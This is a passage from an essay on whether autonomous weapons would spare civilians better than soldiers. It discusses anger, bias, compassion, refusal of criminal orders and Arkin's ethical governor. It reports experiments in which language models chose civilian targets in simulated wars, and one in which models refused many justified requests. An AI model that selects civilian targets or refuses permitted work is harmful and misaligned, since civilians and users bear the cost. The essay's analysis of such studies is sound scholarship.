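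Seneca answers the claim that anger makes men better fighters by saying that the same is true of drunkenness. He also describes what a modern study might call bias. Angry men, he says, refuse to listen to evidence and cling to their verdict even when it is wrong. He adds that they punish unequally, because whoever meets them first suffers most, as a farmer might if he walked past a military post the morning after an ambush.

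The link between anger and mistreatment in the Iraq survey partly supports Seneca. But the survey measured anger in general, so it cannot show how many soldiers intervened because they were angry at an abuse. Aristotle would have expected most angry soldiers to behave badly, since he thought too much anger was more common than too little.

Seneca's view supports Arkin more than Aristotle's does. If anger contributes nothing to good fighting, a machine loses nothing by lacking it. But Seneca never claimed that the absence of anger was enough. He says a good man whose father is being murdered will defend him out of duty, "using judgement, using foresight". Reason guides this man where others would expect anger to, so Seneca's view doesn't support a weapon that lacks both.

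According to Seneca's *On Anger*, wild beasts have fury and impulses but not anger, since anger arises only where reason can also exist. They "know no more how to be angry than they know how to pardon", and both human virtues and vices are beyond them. On this view, a drone is more like a wild beast than a sage, because it cannot reason in Seneca's sense.

In *Of Anger*, Seneca observes that even the bravest man often turns pale while putting on his armour, and that the boldest soldier's knees shake for a moment at the signal for battle. He counts these as impulses of the body and says that passion begins only when a person gives way to them. On this view, mastering fear or anger means refusing to give way to such impulses, which a drone does not have.

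This distinction may not matter to the farmer on an ordinary evening, but it does when the orders are bad. Suppose the officer lost a friend in last night's attack. In his anger he lowers the drone's threshold and widens the target description from adults carrying long weapons to all adult men near the post. A soldier who has mastered his own anger has some understanding of why revenge on villagers is wrong, and he can recognise it in an order. The drone has no anger, but it also can't recognise the officer's revenge, so it attacks whoever fits the new description.

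### The people who remain

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens made a broader version of this point in a 2012 response to Arkin. He sympathises with Arkin's motive and agrees that if people build such machines, they ought to program them to behave ethically. But he thinks it unclear whether the machines could behave more ethically than humans. He adds that people would remain in the war alongside the machines and would keep committing wrongs, especially since they will face complicated new moral problems in automated warfare.

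Tonkens's most important objection is that even if Arkin is right about the machines, they might act better than soldiers in certain situations without making the war as a whole any better. In the village example, drones kill 9 farmers in a thousand encounters and soldiers kill 45. If drones are so cheap and safe to use that commanders send them to more than five times as many villages, more farmers will die than before, even though each encounter is less dangerous. Arkin himself lists the concerns that such weapons would make wars easier to start and damage squad cohesion, and refers readers to his other writings for answers.

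Tonkens also doubts that armed robots are the best protection against human wrongdoing. To show that they are, one would have to compare them with other remedies, not only with today's soldiers. The ethics training in Iraq, for instance, was cheap and quick, and it probably helped. Arkin could fairly reply that such training may do nothing about honest mistakes, and that armies have tried laws and training for 150 years without ending atrocities. Still, the failings of human soldiers do not by themselves justify building autonomous weapons.

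Arkin may still be right about the machines, but he has to measure the right thing. His test for accepting the weapons is whether they spare noncombatants better than soldiers do. One could apply that test to a whole campaign, including the strikes that commanders would never have ordered if they had had to send people.

### Prejudice without hatred

A drone can treat one people worse than another even though it lacks hatred, which is among the worst motives a soldier can have, because people make choices at several stages before it flies. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes how image recognition works. The software processes a picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. People first collect many pictures and label them, for example as "enemy" or not. A neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples, then finds whichever features help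 predict the labels. Given a new picture, it returns a category and a confidence percentage.

The network learns to predict the labels, whether or not they correctly identify enemies. Suppose soldiers who served in the village war label the pictures from it. When a picture is unclear, they mark men in traditional dress as fighters twice as often as men in jeans. The network will then learn to treat traditional dress as a sign of a fighter. The labellers need not hate anyone to do this, and may be making the same kind of error as the cadets who mistook tools for weapons. The legal scholar Marta Bo, whom Heller (2025) quotes in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that people also select the features and evaluate the finished model, so bias can enter at those stages too.

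Prejudice can also be written into the target profile, even if the weapon uses no machine learning. Renic and Schwarz recall that American forces in Vietnam saw a potential enemy in anyone who wore a conical hat or the loose clothes that they called "black pajamas". Millions of peasants dressed like that. An officer could enter the same description into a weapon in a few seconds, and even if the weapon recognised the clothes perfectly, it would treat civilians who wore them as targets.

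A low overall error rate can hide this kind of injustice. In the village example, the drones kill 9 of 900 farmers, or 1%. Suppose that 90 of the farmers belong to a minority who dress like the fighters, and that 6 of the 9 dead come from this group. A minority farmer then has a 6.7% chance of being killed in an encounter with a drone, while any other farmer has a 0.4% chance. If soldiers spread their 45 killings evenly, they would kill four or five minority farmers, so using drones would save 36 lives overall but leave the minority worse off. Real soldiers would probably not spread their killings evenly, though, and a prejudiced army might do far more harm to the minority than the drones would.

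Armies seldom let outsiders examine the data behind their weapons, so there is little direct evidence of how biased those weapons are. Tests of other software give some idea of what can go wrong when a machine without emotions makes the decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an experiment in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots, chose targets in simulated conflicts lasting several turns. Every model broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. A measure of how many civilian casualties the models would accept rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

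These programs had no dead friends and no fear of dying, yet their choices grew harsher as the crisis went on. This counts against the belief that escalation comes only from passion. It is weaker evidence about weapons, partly because the programs learned from human writing and may have reproduced the way people write about escalating wars. The experiment also compared models only with one another, so it can't show whether human officers would have done better, and a language model choosing targets in a simulation differs from a camera drone matching shapes. The large gap between the best and worst models suggests that which software an army uses could matter as much as whether it uses software at all.

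Heller accepts that bias in the data is a serious problem, but replies that humans are no better. Soldiers are biased too, and no training can expose them to every situation they will meet. A machine can practise in far more situations because it doesn't need breaks. Engineers can also make its practice more realistic, since they don't have to reproduce the fear that distorts human decisions. Scientists have also reduced bias in AI outside the military.

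Prejudice seems easier to find in software than in a person. Testers can show a program a thousand pictures, change only the clothes, and count how often its output differs. A soldier would soon realise what the test was for. Engineers can also correct every copy of the program at once. Until they do, though, every copy has the same prejudice, whereas a platoon may include someone who grew up among the people the others distrust.

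Correcting the program also requires honest records of who the dead were. If an army lists every man the drone kills as a fighter, the drone will appear never to make a mistake, and engineers who train the next version on those records will strengthen the prejudice. The advantage Heller describes therefore depends on the army's willingness to find out whom it has killed.

### Cold atrocities

While the objections so far have been about what machines would fail to fix, Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate one kind of wrongdoing than to prevent it. They accept that rage, fear and hatred have led soldiers to murder innocent people throughout history, but they think Arkin and others overlook this other kind, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover called "cold violence".

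Killing without anger can still be inhumane, as Seneca illustrates. To show that killing need not involve anger, he mentions that people put down mad dogs and slaughter sick sheep to protect the flock. In the same passage he says that "we drown even children who at birth are weakly and abnormal", and he approves, because reason and not anger separates the harmful from the sound. He also considers it a fault of anger that angry people tire after two or three victims and are often held back by pity, while people guided by reason carry out what they have decided. But that tiredness and pity can spare the next victim.

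Renic and Schwarz give several modern examples. In the Second Boer War, the British cleared the country in systematic drives organised like a sporting shoot. They measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and they removed women and children along with anything else that could support the guerrillas. In the Nazi camps, officials sorted prisoners into categories, marked by coloured triangles on their uniforms. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary and a former Ford executive, tried to run the war by numbers, chiefly the body count. One American medic called the result "a real incentivizing of death". In the later drone campaigns against suspected terrorists, the standards for choosing targets slipped as the killing became routine, and President Obama said he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

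Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing. Kelman thought that hostility towards the victims contributed to it but was not the main cause, so he looked for conditions that weaken people's usual inhibitions and named three. Authorisation means that someone in charge has approved the violence, so those who carry it out no longer feel that the decision is theirs. Routinisation divides the work into small technical tasks, so people have few occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation means that people stop seeing the victims as human, so moral rules don't seem to apply to them.

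All three could arise in the village without any malice. The officer approves a class of targets rather than a particular man. A technician updates the software, someone else charges the batteries, and a screen shows a score of 94%, which looks more authoritative than a tired sergeant's opinion. People tend to defer to such outputs, which researchers call automation bias. The man at the ditch has become an object that matches a pattern. If he dies, each of these people will have done their job properly without having to decide that he should be killed.

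This bears on Arkin's second premise. Arkin remarks that the reasons Slim identifies for killing civilians, including deliberate strategies, are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts". The software has no such reasons, but a government using it can. A government that wants to kill every man of military age in a valley needs only a target profile and enough drones. The weapon may even make the crime easier, since the government no longer has to find and keep thousands of people willing to do the killing.

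The historical cases prove less than they might seem to. Renic and Schwarz chose them because they were systematic, but a list of systematic good works would also be long. Both say that they don't regard autonomous weapons as morally close to genocide, and that systematic methods range from the harmless to the murderous. They also value the law of war, itself a system of fixed categories, because it restrains people whose judgement has often failed. Human beings carried out every atrocity on the list, and the feelings of thousands of soldiers and clerks did not stop these crimes. It is therefore unclear how much protection the world would lose by replacing soldiers with machines that have no feelings.

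Renic and Schwarz note that Nazi Germany used new technology to kill at a distance and so avoid the horrors of killing face to face. The trouble its planners took to do this suggests that human reluctance, though too weak to prevent the killing, made it harder to organise.

The best defence of autonomous weapons is that a method isn't abusive just because people can abuse it. Officials can use a census to plan vaccinations or deportations, and the officials are at fault if they use it for deportations. According to Renic and Schwarz, the ethicist Deane Baker similarly argues that autonomous weapons reflect their users' intentions and can therefore comply with law and ethics. An army could use a cold, systematic method to apply a generous rule, such as never attacking anyone within 200 metres of a school, more faithfully than any platoon would.

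Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete. They answer that engineers train these systems rather than simply programming them, that the systems improve by making errors, which in war will kill people, and that frequent updates make them hard to verify. These are good reasons to doubt that the weapons will do what their users intend, but they don't really address Baker's point, which is about what follows when the weapons work. A better answer, which also draws on Kelman, is that some tools take less cooperation to misuse than others. A massacre with rifles needs many people to pull triggers, any of whom may refuse or tell others, while a massacre with drones needs far fewer people. Drones therefore remove an obstacle for an owner who is already wicked, though they don't make him so.

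Replacing soldiers with drones might prevent many small crimes by frightened and angry individuals but make a rare, enormous crime by a government somewhat easier. If drones saved 3,600 farmers in 100,000 encounters like the one at the ditch, but also raised the chance of a massacre of 50,000 people by more than about 7 percentage points, they would be expected to cause more deaths than they prevented. Nobody knows how much drones would really raise that chance. The increase is presumably very small for a state with independent courts, a free press and officers who have refused unlawful orders before, and it could be large for a government that already kills its own citizens. Arkin's case is much stronger for the first kind of state, but weapons developed by one kind will probably spread to the other.

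## What does compassion prevent in war?

The Nazi planners who turned to killing at a distance were trying to get around their own men's reluctance to kill. Opponents of autonomous weapons think such reluctance is partly compassion, and that compassion saves lives in ordinary wars too. They think it can protect civilians whom a soldier might otherwise kill, enemy fighters whom he is allowed to kill, and people targeted by criminal orders.

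### Civilians in a soldier's sights

Human Rights Watch accepts that fear and anger would not sway autonomous weapons but objects, in a passage that Heller quotes, that "they would lack compassion, a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called these machines "merciless weapons" at the November review conference in Geneva, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Rifles are merciless too, so the complaint matters only if the person the machine replaces might have felt something that would have stopped him from killing.

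Compassion can restrain a soldier when the law fails to. The law forbids him to shoot a woman who has taken no part in the fighting, but he may want revenge or doubt that anyone will punish him. If he then sees that she is shaking, he may find that he can't shoot her. For this to happen, he has to be able to see her and have a moment to react.

Some scholars also make compassion part of the first barrier. Peter Asaro, whom Heller quotes, writes that IHL explicitly requires combatants to apply compassion. Heller replies that the law forbids the deliberate killing of civilians whatever a soldier feels, and doesn't oblige him to spare a fighter who is not hors de combat. This seems right, since a soldier who spares civilians only because he fears a court martial has still obeyed the rule of distinction.

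Heller first objects that the moral version of the argument is based on an old-fashioned idea of war. He argues that compassion is irrelevant to someone dropping bombs from 25,000 feet or firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away, and hardly more relevant to a drone operator on another continent, who sees people as little more than moving smudges.

Armies can keep a person in the process and still leave no room for compassion. Human rights lawyer Kenneth Roth is a critic of AI weapons, but his *AI weapons systems are already here* gives an example of this. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military used a program called Lavender to pick out people in Gaza whose phone use resembled that of Hamas members. A second program tracked suspects to their homes, so the strikes often killed their families too. Intelligence officers had to approve each target before others carried out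 the attack. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved and launched the strikes, but an officer who has only 20 seconds and a name on a list does not have a person in front of him to pity.

So how much compassion an army would lose depends on which soldiers the machines replace. It would lose little if autonomous drones replaced a rocket battery, but it might lose a good deal if they replaced the sentries at the village post, who can see a man bend down to lift a sluice board. Arkin proposes machines for jobs such as clearing rooms and guarding perimeters, where a soldier often sees the person he might shoot. Heller's point about distance is therefore a weak defence of Arkin's proposal.

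Heller also argues that compassion can't prevent mistakes, which cause most civilian deaths in the campaigns for which there are estimates. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter doesn't know there is a civilian to feel compassion for. However, compassion can affect how carefully a soldier looks before he decides to shoot. Someone who would hate to kill a farmer may wait another ten seconds, and may then see that what he took for a rifle is a hoe. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

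Heller asks critics to count the failures of compassion along with its successes. He cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 conflicts in which people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He infers that soldiers fail to show compassion far more often than they show it.

That inference is less secure than it looks, because massacres leave far more evidence than acts of restraint. A massacre leaves bodies and witnesses, and sometimes leads to a trial, while a soldier who decides not to shoot may never mention it to anyone. The list does show that compassion is an unreliable safeguard, since it failed at least a thousand times a year in each of the 20 places. It doesn't show that machines would have done better. A government or militia that kills civilians as a policy would presumably give its machines the same policy.

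### The naked soldier

Compassion can also save people whom a soldier has a right to kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. Heller retells one of these stories, from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. A group of British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he hadn't noticed he was in full view. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Walzer calls such a man the "naked soldier", and he admires the decision.

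Their sergeant told them they should have killed the man, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

The German had no right to be spared. He was a combatant, he had not surrendered, and he could have picked up a rifle and fired back a minute later. The British could have shot him without breaking any law or, on the usual view of war, wronging him. But being permitted to kill him did not give them a reason to. His life mattered to him as much as a farmer's does to the farmer, and killing him that morning was not urgent. Philosophers call acts like sparing him supererogatory, which means that they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Forgiving a poor man's debt is an example from outside war.

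Alexander Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, bases an argument against autonomous weapons on cases like this. As Heller reports it, the argument starts from the thought that an enemy is still a fellow human being "with one life to live". A person about to use force can decide not to, even when the target is lawful and the order is justified. Leveringhaus wants to protect this freedom not to pull the trigger, and he thinks it can survive only if a human being is at the point where the force is delivered. He doesn't say soldiers should always use this freedom. Pity would be out of place, he says, towards members of a genocidal militia on their way to a massacre.

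In The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired American army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff compares an autonomous weapon with a computer that passes sentence in court. A human judge can discover during the trial that something nobody had thought of beforehand is relevant, and this leaves room for mercy. Pfaff suspects that however many factors an autonomous weapon took into account, they would only be reasons to harm someone, not reasons to refrain. For example, a target profile at Anzio would not have included the weather as a reason to hold fire.

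Heller responds by agreeing with the sergeant that sparing an enemy can get people on one's own side killed. He adds that soldiers can't know what an enemy they spare will do afterwards, and that the German at Anzio may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. Leveringhaus thinks a little mercy is unlikely to weaken an army. Heller replies that this is true only while mercy is rare, because an army whose soldiers often refused to kill the enemy would lose the war. That would be good if the army were the aggressor and terrible if it were defending itself.

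The sergeant's objection is the strongest because it concerns a particular and likely danger. The objection that the man at Anzio may have committed a crime later is weaker, because he may also have deserted or been captured the next day, and the soldiers had no evidence either way. A man's unknown future is a poor reason either to kill him or to spare him. The objection that an army could become too merciful to fight is also weaker, because nobody has proposed such an army, and soldiers who let a sunbather go might still fire at men who are attacking them.

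The harder objection is that mercy is rare. Heller cites figures from Vietnam showing that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat, and concludes that keeping "the mere possibility" of mercy is no persuasive argument against autonomous weapons. But neither this figure nor Marshall's much lower one for the Second World War shows how many soldiers sometimes held their fire, because both measure only how many fired. A soldier who shot at the enemy fifty times and let one man go would be among the 90%.

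If mercy is very rare, Leveringhaus can't claim that it saves large numbers of fighters, but he can still claim that something valuable is lost when nobody can show mercy any more. Similarly, most prisoners never receive a pardon, but a country that abolished pardons would still lose something, and a few prisoners would lose a great deal.

The possibility of mercy makes an attack less cruel only if there is a real chance of it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller cites, asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aeroplane might in principle be merciful. It surely isn't if nobody below has any realistic hope of mercy. The poet Robert Graves had a better chance to be merciful when he was a sniper in the First World War. In his memoir *Goodbye to All That*, he describes seeing a German taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He disliked the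 idea of shooting a naked man, but this didn't save the German, because Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him. Graves could feel compassion at that distance because he had a telescopic sight, so what a soldier can see matters more than how far away he is.

Leveringhaus's argument therefore gives a pro tanto reason to keep people in some jobs, such as sniper or sentry, but hardly any reason to keep them in bombers. Even for snipers and sentries, the reason is not very strong. If drones in the village case spared 36 farmers whom soldiers would have killed, it would be hard to justify keeping the soldiers to the farmers' families on the grounds that soldiers sometimes let a fighter go, because the farmers had a right to live that the fighters did not have.

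Pfaff borrows a principle from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum that those who follow a policy can claim to act for a person's sake if the policy is sometimes to his advantage and never to his disadvantage. The Strategy Bridge article concludes that if machines aim better and never kill from rage or fatigue, an army that uses them shows respect for the people it might otherwise have killed. The idea is attractive because it places compassion in the decision to buy the weapon rather than the decision to fire it. But the condition "never to his disadvantage" is hard to meet. The man at Anzio would have been worse off with a machine watching him, and so would any farmer whom a patient soldier would have recognised but the machine would not. An army could still argue that fewer people die overall when it uses machines, but that would not show that it acts for the sake of each person.

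### Soldiers who refuse

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw bodies from the air and gradually understood what was happening. He landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers advancing on them, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers to safety. His crew pulled a living child from a ditch full of bodies. Thompson reported the killing to his superiors, which helped end it.

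Some of the soldiers on the ground also refused to shoot, but most of those who received the order carried it out. My Lai is awkward for both sides because it shows that one crew can save people whom nobody else on the scene would have saved, and that soldiers with the usual human capacity for compassion can still kill hundreds of people.

Roth gives an example of refusal working on a far larger scale in 2011, when crowds filled Tahrir Square in Cairo to demand the removal of President Hosni Mubarak. Roth writes that Mubarak's fall became certain once the army made clear it would not fire on the crowds. He thinks killer robots would have had "no such qualms" and might have kept Mubarak in power. He adds that the text negotiated in Geneva covers only war, not repression. Human Rights Watch has warned about the same gap, and its report, quoted by Common Dreams, says the weapons would have difficulty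 distinguishing peaceful protesters from violent ones.

It isn't clear that compassion explains what the Egyptian army did. The generals had their own interests to protect, and they may have doubted that conscripts would obey an order to shoot people like their brothers and neighbours. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 people, by Human Rights Watch's count, while breaking up a protest camp in another part of Cairo. But Roth's point doesn't require the generals to have been kind, because a ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse may never give the order, though the lives saved this way can't be counted.

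Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a weapon which cannot make moral judgements cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. The roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn add that robots have no values of their own by which to judge an order unlawful. Heller, who cites both papers, answers that a machine doesn't need values to resist such an order, because engineers could build in the basic rules of IHL so that no operator or commander can override them. The weapon would then be unable to attack anything it classified as civilian. He quotes Arkin's design, in which the rules that apply to every mission sit in the machine's long-term memory and nobody can change them without a special "two-key permission", so a commander acting alone could not switch them off.

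Heller thinks such a machine would be better than soldiers, who can disobey illegal orders but seem much more likely to carry them out. His view gets some support from the Norwegian cadets who were willing to shoot at unidentified people.

The proposal would work well against an officer who loses his temper. Suppose the officer in the village case orders the drone to attack a house that its software classifies as a home. The drone does not attack, and he can't find anyone willing to turn the second key. The proposal would work less well if he left the rule unchanged but widened the target description to all adult men near the post. The software would then not classify the farmer as a civilian, so the prohibition would not apply to him.

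The second key also brings back the human judgement that the machine was supposed to replace. It protects villagers only if its holder might refuse to use it, for the same reasons that a soldier would refuse. It may still be easier to choose two careful people and give them time to think than to count on every frightened private. But if one government appoints both keyholders and wants the massacre, the second key adds little protection.

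Governments may also refuse to adopt prohibitions at all. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch takes this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because an army can refuse to let a supplier set the rules and still keep strict rules of its own. But the dispute does show that a prohibition lasts only as long as the weapon's owners want it, unless someone else can enforce it.

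Soldiers can refuse a criminal order individually, while drones running the same program would all obey or all refuse. Suppose that each of a hundred soldiers has a 5% chance of refusing, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one refuses is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the program controlling a hundred drones has a 5% chance of blocking the order, then in 95 cases out of 100 every drone carries it out. Real soldiers do not decide independently, and one refusal may save nobody. But one person who refuses can also warn the victims, protect them as Thompson did, or tell a journalist. A program with a 95% chance of blocking the order would do better than the soldiers, because it would nearly always prevent the whole massacre, which a few scattered refusals could not do.

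### What it means when a chatbot says no

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that offers some evidence on whether software can recognise a criminal request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 prompts designed to draw out violations of IHL, such as advice on attacking civilians or using forbidden weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, among them GPT-4o, refused more than 98%, which is better than most people would expect from a platoon of soldiers. Some models refused without explanation, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its reasons in 80% of cases.

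GPT-4o was also one of the three models in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which ran 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose civilian objects as targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per conflict and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The two results are compatible, because a model can be good at recognising a war crime described to it and still select one as a means of winning. The prompt in the first experiment described the crime, while in the second each model played a country in a crisis and picked its own actions turn by turn, without anyone having to ask for anything illegal.

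Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may do better. *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls the refusals fragile and says there is no guarantee that they would persist over long exchanges, under deliberate pressure, or when a model acts more independently. An army could also retrain a model until it stopped refusing. The software in a small attack drone receives pictures and a target profile rather than requests, and a profile drawn up for a massacre may look much like any other.

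A machine that refuses is not necessarily exercising moral judgement. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models would help people get round rules that did not deserve obedience because an illegitimate authority had imposed them, they were deeply unjust or absurd, or the case was a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even though the requests raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience but still declined to help.

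To protect villagers at My Lai, Thompson threatened to fire on troops of his own army, which almost any list of rules for a weapon would forbid. A machine that reliably obeyed a ban on shooting civilians would have killed nobody in the village, a great improvement on the soldiers who did the shooting. But in Thompson's place, it would probably also have obeyed a ban on threatening Americans, and the people he rescued would have died.

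### When compassion goes wrong

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom criticises empathy, which is closely related to compassion. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses our concern on one person and leaves out everyone else. He says we feel it most easily for people who are nearby, attractive or like ourselves. He describes an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri Summers, a gravely ill girl waiting for treatment. Those first encouraged to imagine her feelings tended to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more.

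Bloom argues that feeling for a victim can make us crueller towards whoever we blame. In war, the people closest to a soldier are his comrades, and if he cared nothing for them, he would have no reason to avenge them. The company that carried out the My Lai massacre had lost men to mines and booby traps in the preceding weeks, including a sergeant two days before. In the Iraq survey, troops who had lost a member of their team reported more violations.

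Roth quotes an Israeli soldier from a unit in which everyone had lost people in the Hamas attack. "The machine did it coldly," the soldier said. "And that made it easier." He trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

He may have been right about the grieving friend, but people still decided how much evidence the machine needed and how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. Roth says that the military accepted the expected deaths of 20 people to kill one suspected low-ranking fighter, and conceded that about 10% of its human targets did not belong to the Hamas military wing. He thinks that the people who set these limits may have valued Palestinian lives less in the fury after the attack. If so, grief influenced the policy, which could affect thousands of strikes, even if the machine kept it out of individual decisions.

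Bloom's criticism applies less to compassion than to empathy. He recommends compassion guided by reason, by which he means caring about people without taking on their feelings. A medic can care for a wounded enemy in this way while her own friends are in pain nearby. But compassion, like empathy, is stronger for some people than for others. The soldiers at Anzio saw a man doing what they would have liked to do themselves, and they might not have been as gentle with someone whose face, clothes and pleasures were strange to them.

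Compassion can favour the neighbour over the stranger, which is a reason to want the law as well, since it protects both equally. A soldier who lets compassion move him to spare more people than the law requires, but never fewer, gets most of its benefit and avoids the favouritism. This takes some discipline, which a soldier who has just buried a friend may not have.

### Counting both sides: an illustrative example

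Whether people would be safer without soldiers' feelings, good and bad, depends on a number that is easy to get wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in the thousand encounters at the village soldiers kill 45 farmers, 20 out of fear, anger or revenge and 25 by honest mistake. Suppose also that compassion saves another 40. In 30 of these cases, a soldier is angry or frightened enough to shoot, but holds his fire when he sees the farmer's face. In the other 10, a calm soldier is unsure what he is looking at and keeps looking because he would hate to kill a farmer.

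The machine in the last row of the table has none of these feelings, but it recognises farmers exactly as well as a soldier who doesn't take that extra look.

| Who decides | Killed from anger, fear or revenge | Killed by mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers as they are | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Soldiers without compassion | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Soldiers without anger, fear or revenge | 0 | 25 | 25 |
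| Machine | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The machine kills 10 fewer farmers than the soldiers do, even though compassion prevents 40 deaths and the bad feelings cause only 20. Of those 40 deaths, 30 would have come from anger and fear, which a machine doesn't have. The result therefore depends on how many deaths compassion prevents that have some other cause. Here there are 10, all from mistakes that the soldiers avoid by taking extra care, and the bad feelings cause twice as many. If that care had saved 25 farmers instead of 10, the machine would have killed 50, more than the soldiers.

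Soldiers with compassion but no anger have the lowest total in the table. No army has such soldiers, but ethics training tries to move real ones in that direction. The table doesn't count mercy towards fighters, because sparing someone who may lawfully be killed prevents no wrongful death, so anyone who values that mercy has to add it separately.

The table also omits criminal orders, which could reverse the result. Suppose a commander orders the killing of all 300 people in a village, and refusals and rescues by soldiers save 60 of them on average. A machine that always obeys would kill all 300. The machine saves 10 farmers in every thousand ordinary encounters, so it would lose its advantage if such an order came more often than once in 6,000 encounters.

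A built-in prohibition changes this a great deal. Soldiers kill 240 people for each of these orders, so a machine whose prohibition held more than one time in five would kill fewer on average. That is a low standard, but the prohibition has to hold against the commander who wants the massacre, and perhaps against the government that employs him. He might also give such orders more often if he no longer had to worry that soldiers would refuse. If he gave them twice as often, the prohibition would have to hold three times in five to match the soldiers.

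## Can moral judgement be built into a machine?

With funding from the US Army, Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech worked out how a robot could check each attack against the law of war before carrying it out. The design includes a prohibition that no single commander can switch off. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the design's two main parts. An "ethical governor" can block an attack, and an "ethical adaptor" takes weapons away from a robot that has done more harm than it predicted. The design is probably still the clearest attempt to turn the morality of war into rules for a machine.

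### The ethical governor

Arkin's governor is named after the device James Watt used to stop steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the weapons. In the laboratory's simulations, the software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.

The governor makes its checks in a fixed order. It confirms that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that there is a military need. It then checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. If they haven't, the robot can move to get a better look. The governor next checks a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, each written as a short logical formula. One applies when the target is near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks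 the attack and reports the reason to the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot sends a request for friendly forces to take him prisoner.

Even if an attack breaks no prohibition, the robot carries it out only if one of the mission's rules requires it, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. This is stricter than the law, which generally permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants even without an order. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons and aiming points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

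In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in an area where it has permission to attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Most people would welcome this result, but the rule doesn't take the funeral into account, so it would not have protected the mourners if the burial had been in an ordinary field.

### The governor at the ditch

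Suppose the drone over the village has a governor, the man at the ditch really is a fighter, and two children are drawing water a few steps away from him.

| Check | What happens | The human judgement already in it |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone authorised force and accepted responsibility? | Yes, the officer did so at launch | That the threat this evening justifies killing |
| Is the identification certain enough? | Yes, the image scores 94% and the threshold is 90% | How great a risk of killing a farmer is acceptable |
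| Does any prohibition apply? | No, there is no school or clinic nearby, and the software has classed the man as a fighter | Which people and places to protect, and what counts as "nearby" |
| Do the mission's rules require an attack? | Yes, they say to attack armed adults near the post | That armed adults near the post are enemies |
| Is the expected civilian harm low enough? | Yes, because the officer graded the target 2 out of 5 | How much harm to children is acceptable to stop one fighter |

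The last row follows Arkin's prototype, which graded the military importance of targets from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no expected harm to civilians for a target graded 1, a low level of harm for a target graded 2, and a high level for a target graded 5. The designers stressed that these settings were hypothetical. In one of their examples, two dead civilians counted as a low level of harm. With these settings, the children's lives depend on whether the officer entered a 1 or a 2 an hour before anyone knew they would be there.

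The governor can still be useful. An officer choosing a grade away from the fighting may choose better than a frightened soldier in the middle of it, and a lawyer can check the grade afterwards. But the governor only applies judgements that people made earlier about a kind of situation. Arkin would probably accept this description, since he defines a robot's autonomy as delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance.

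The design also assumes that the robot can do the hardest part, which is to tell fighters from civilians and estimate its own uncertainty. Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor only in simulation. In 2010, Arkin called the work "very preliminary" and said that nobody had yet worked out how to put treaties into a form that a machine can use.

An operator can override the governor. Hyman reports that a message would then go to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

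### A number called guilt

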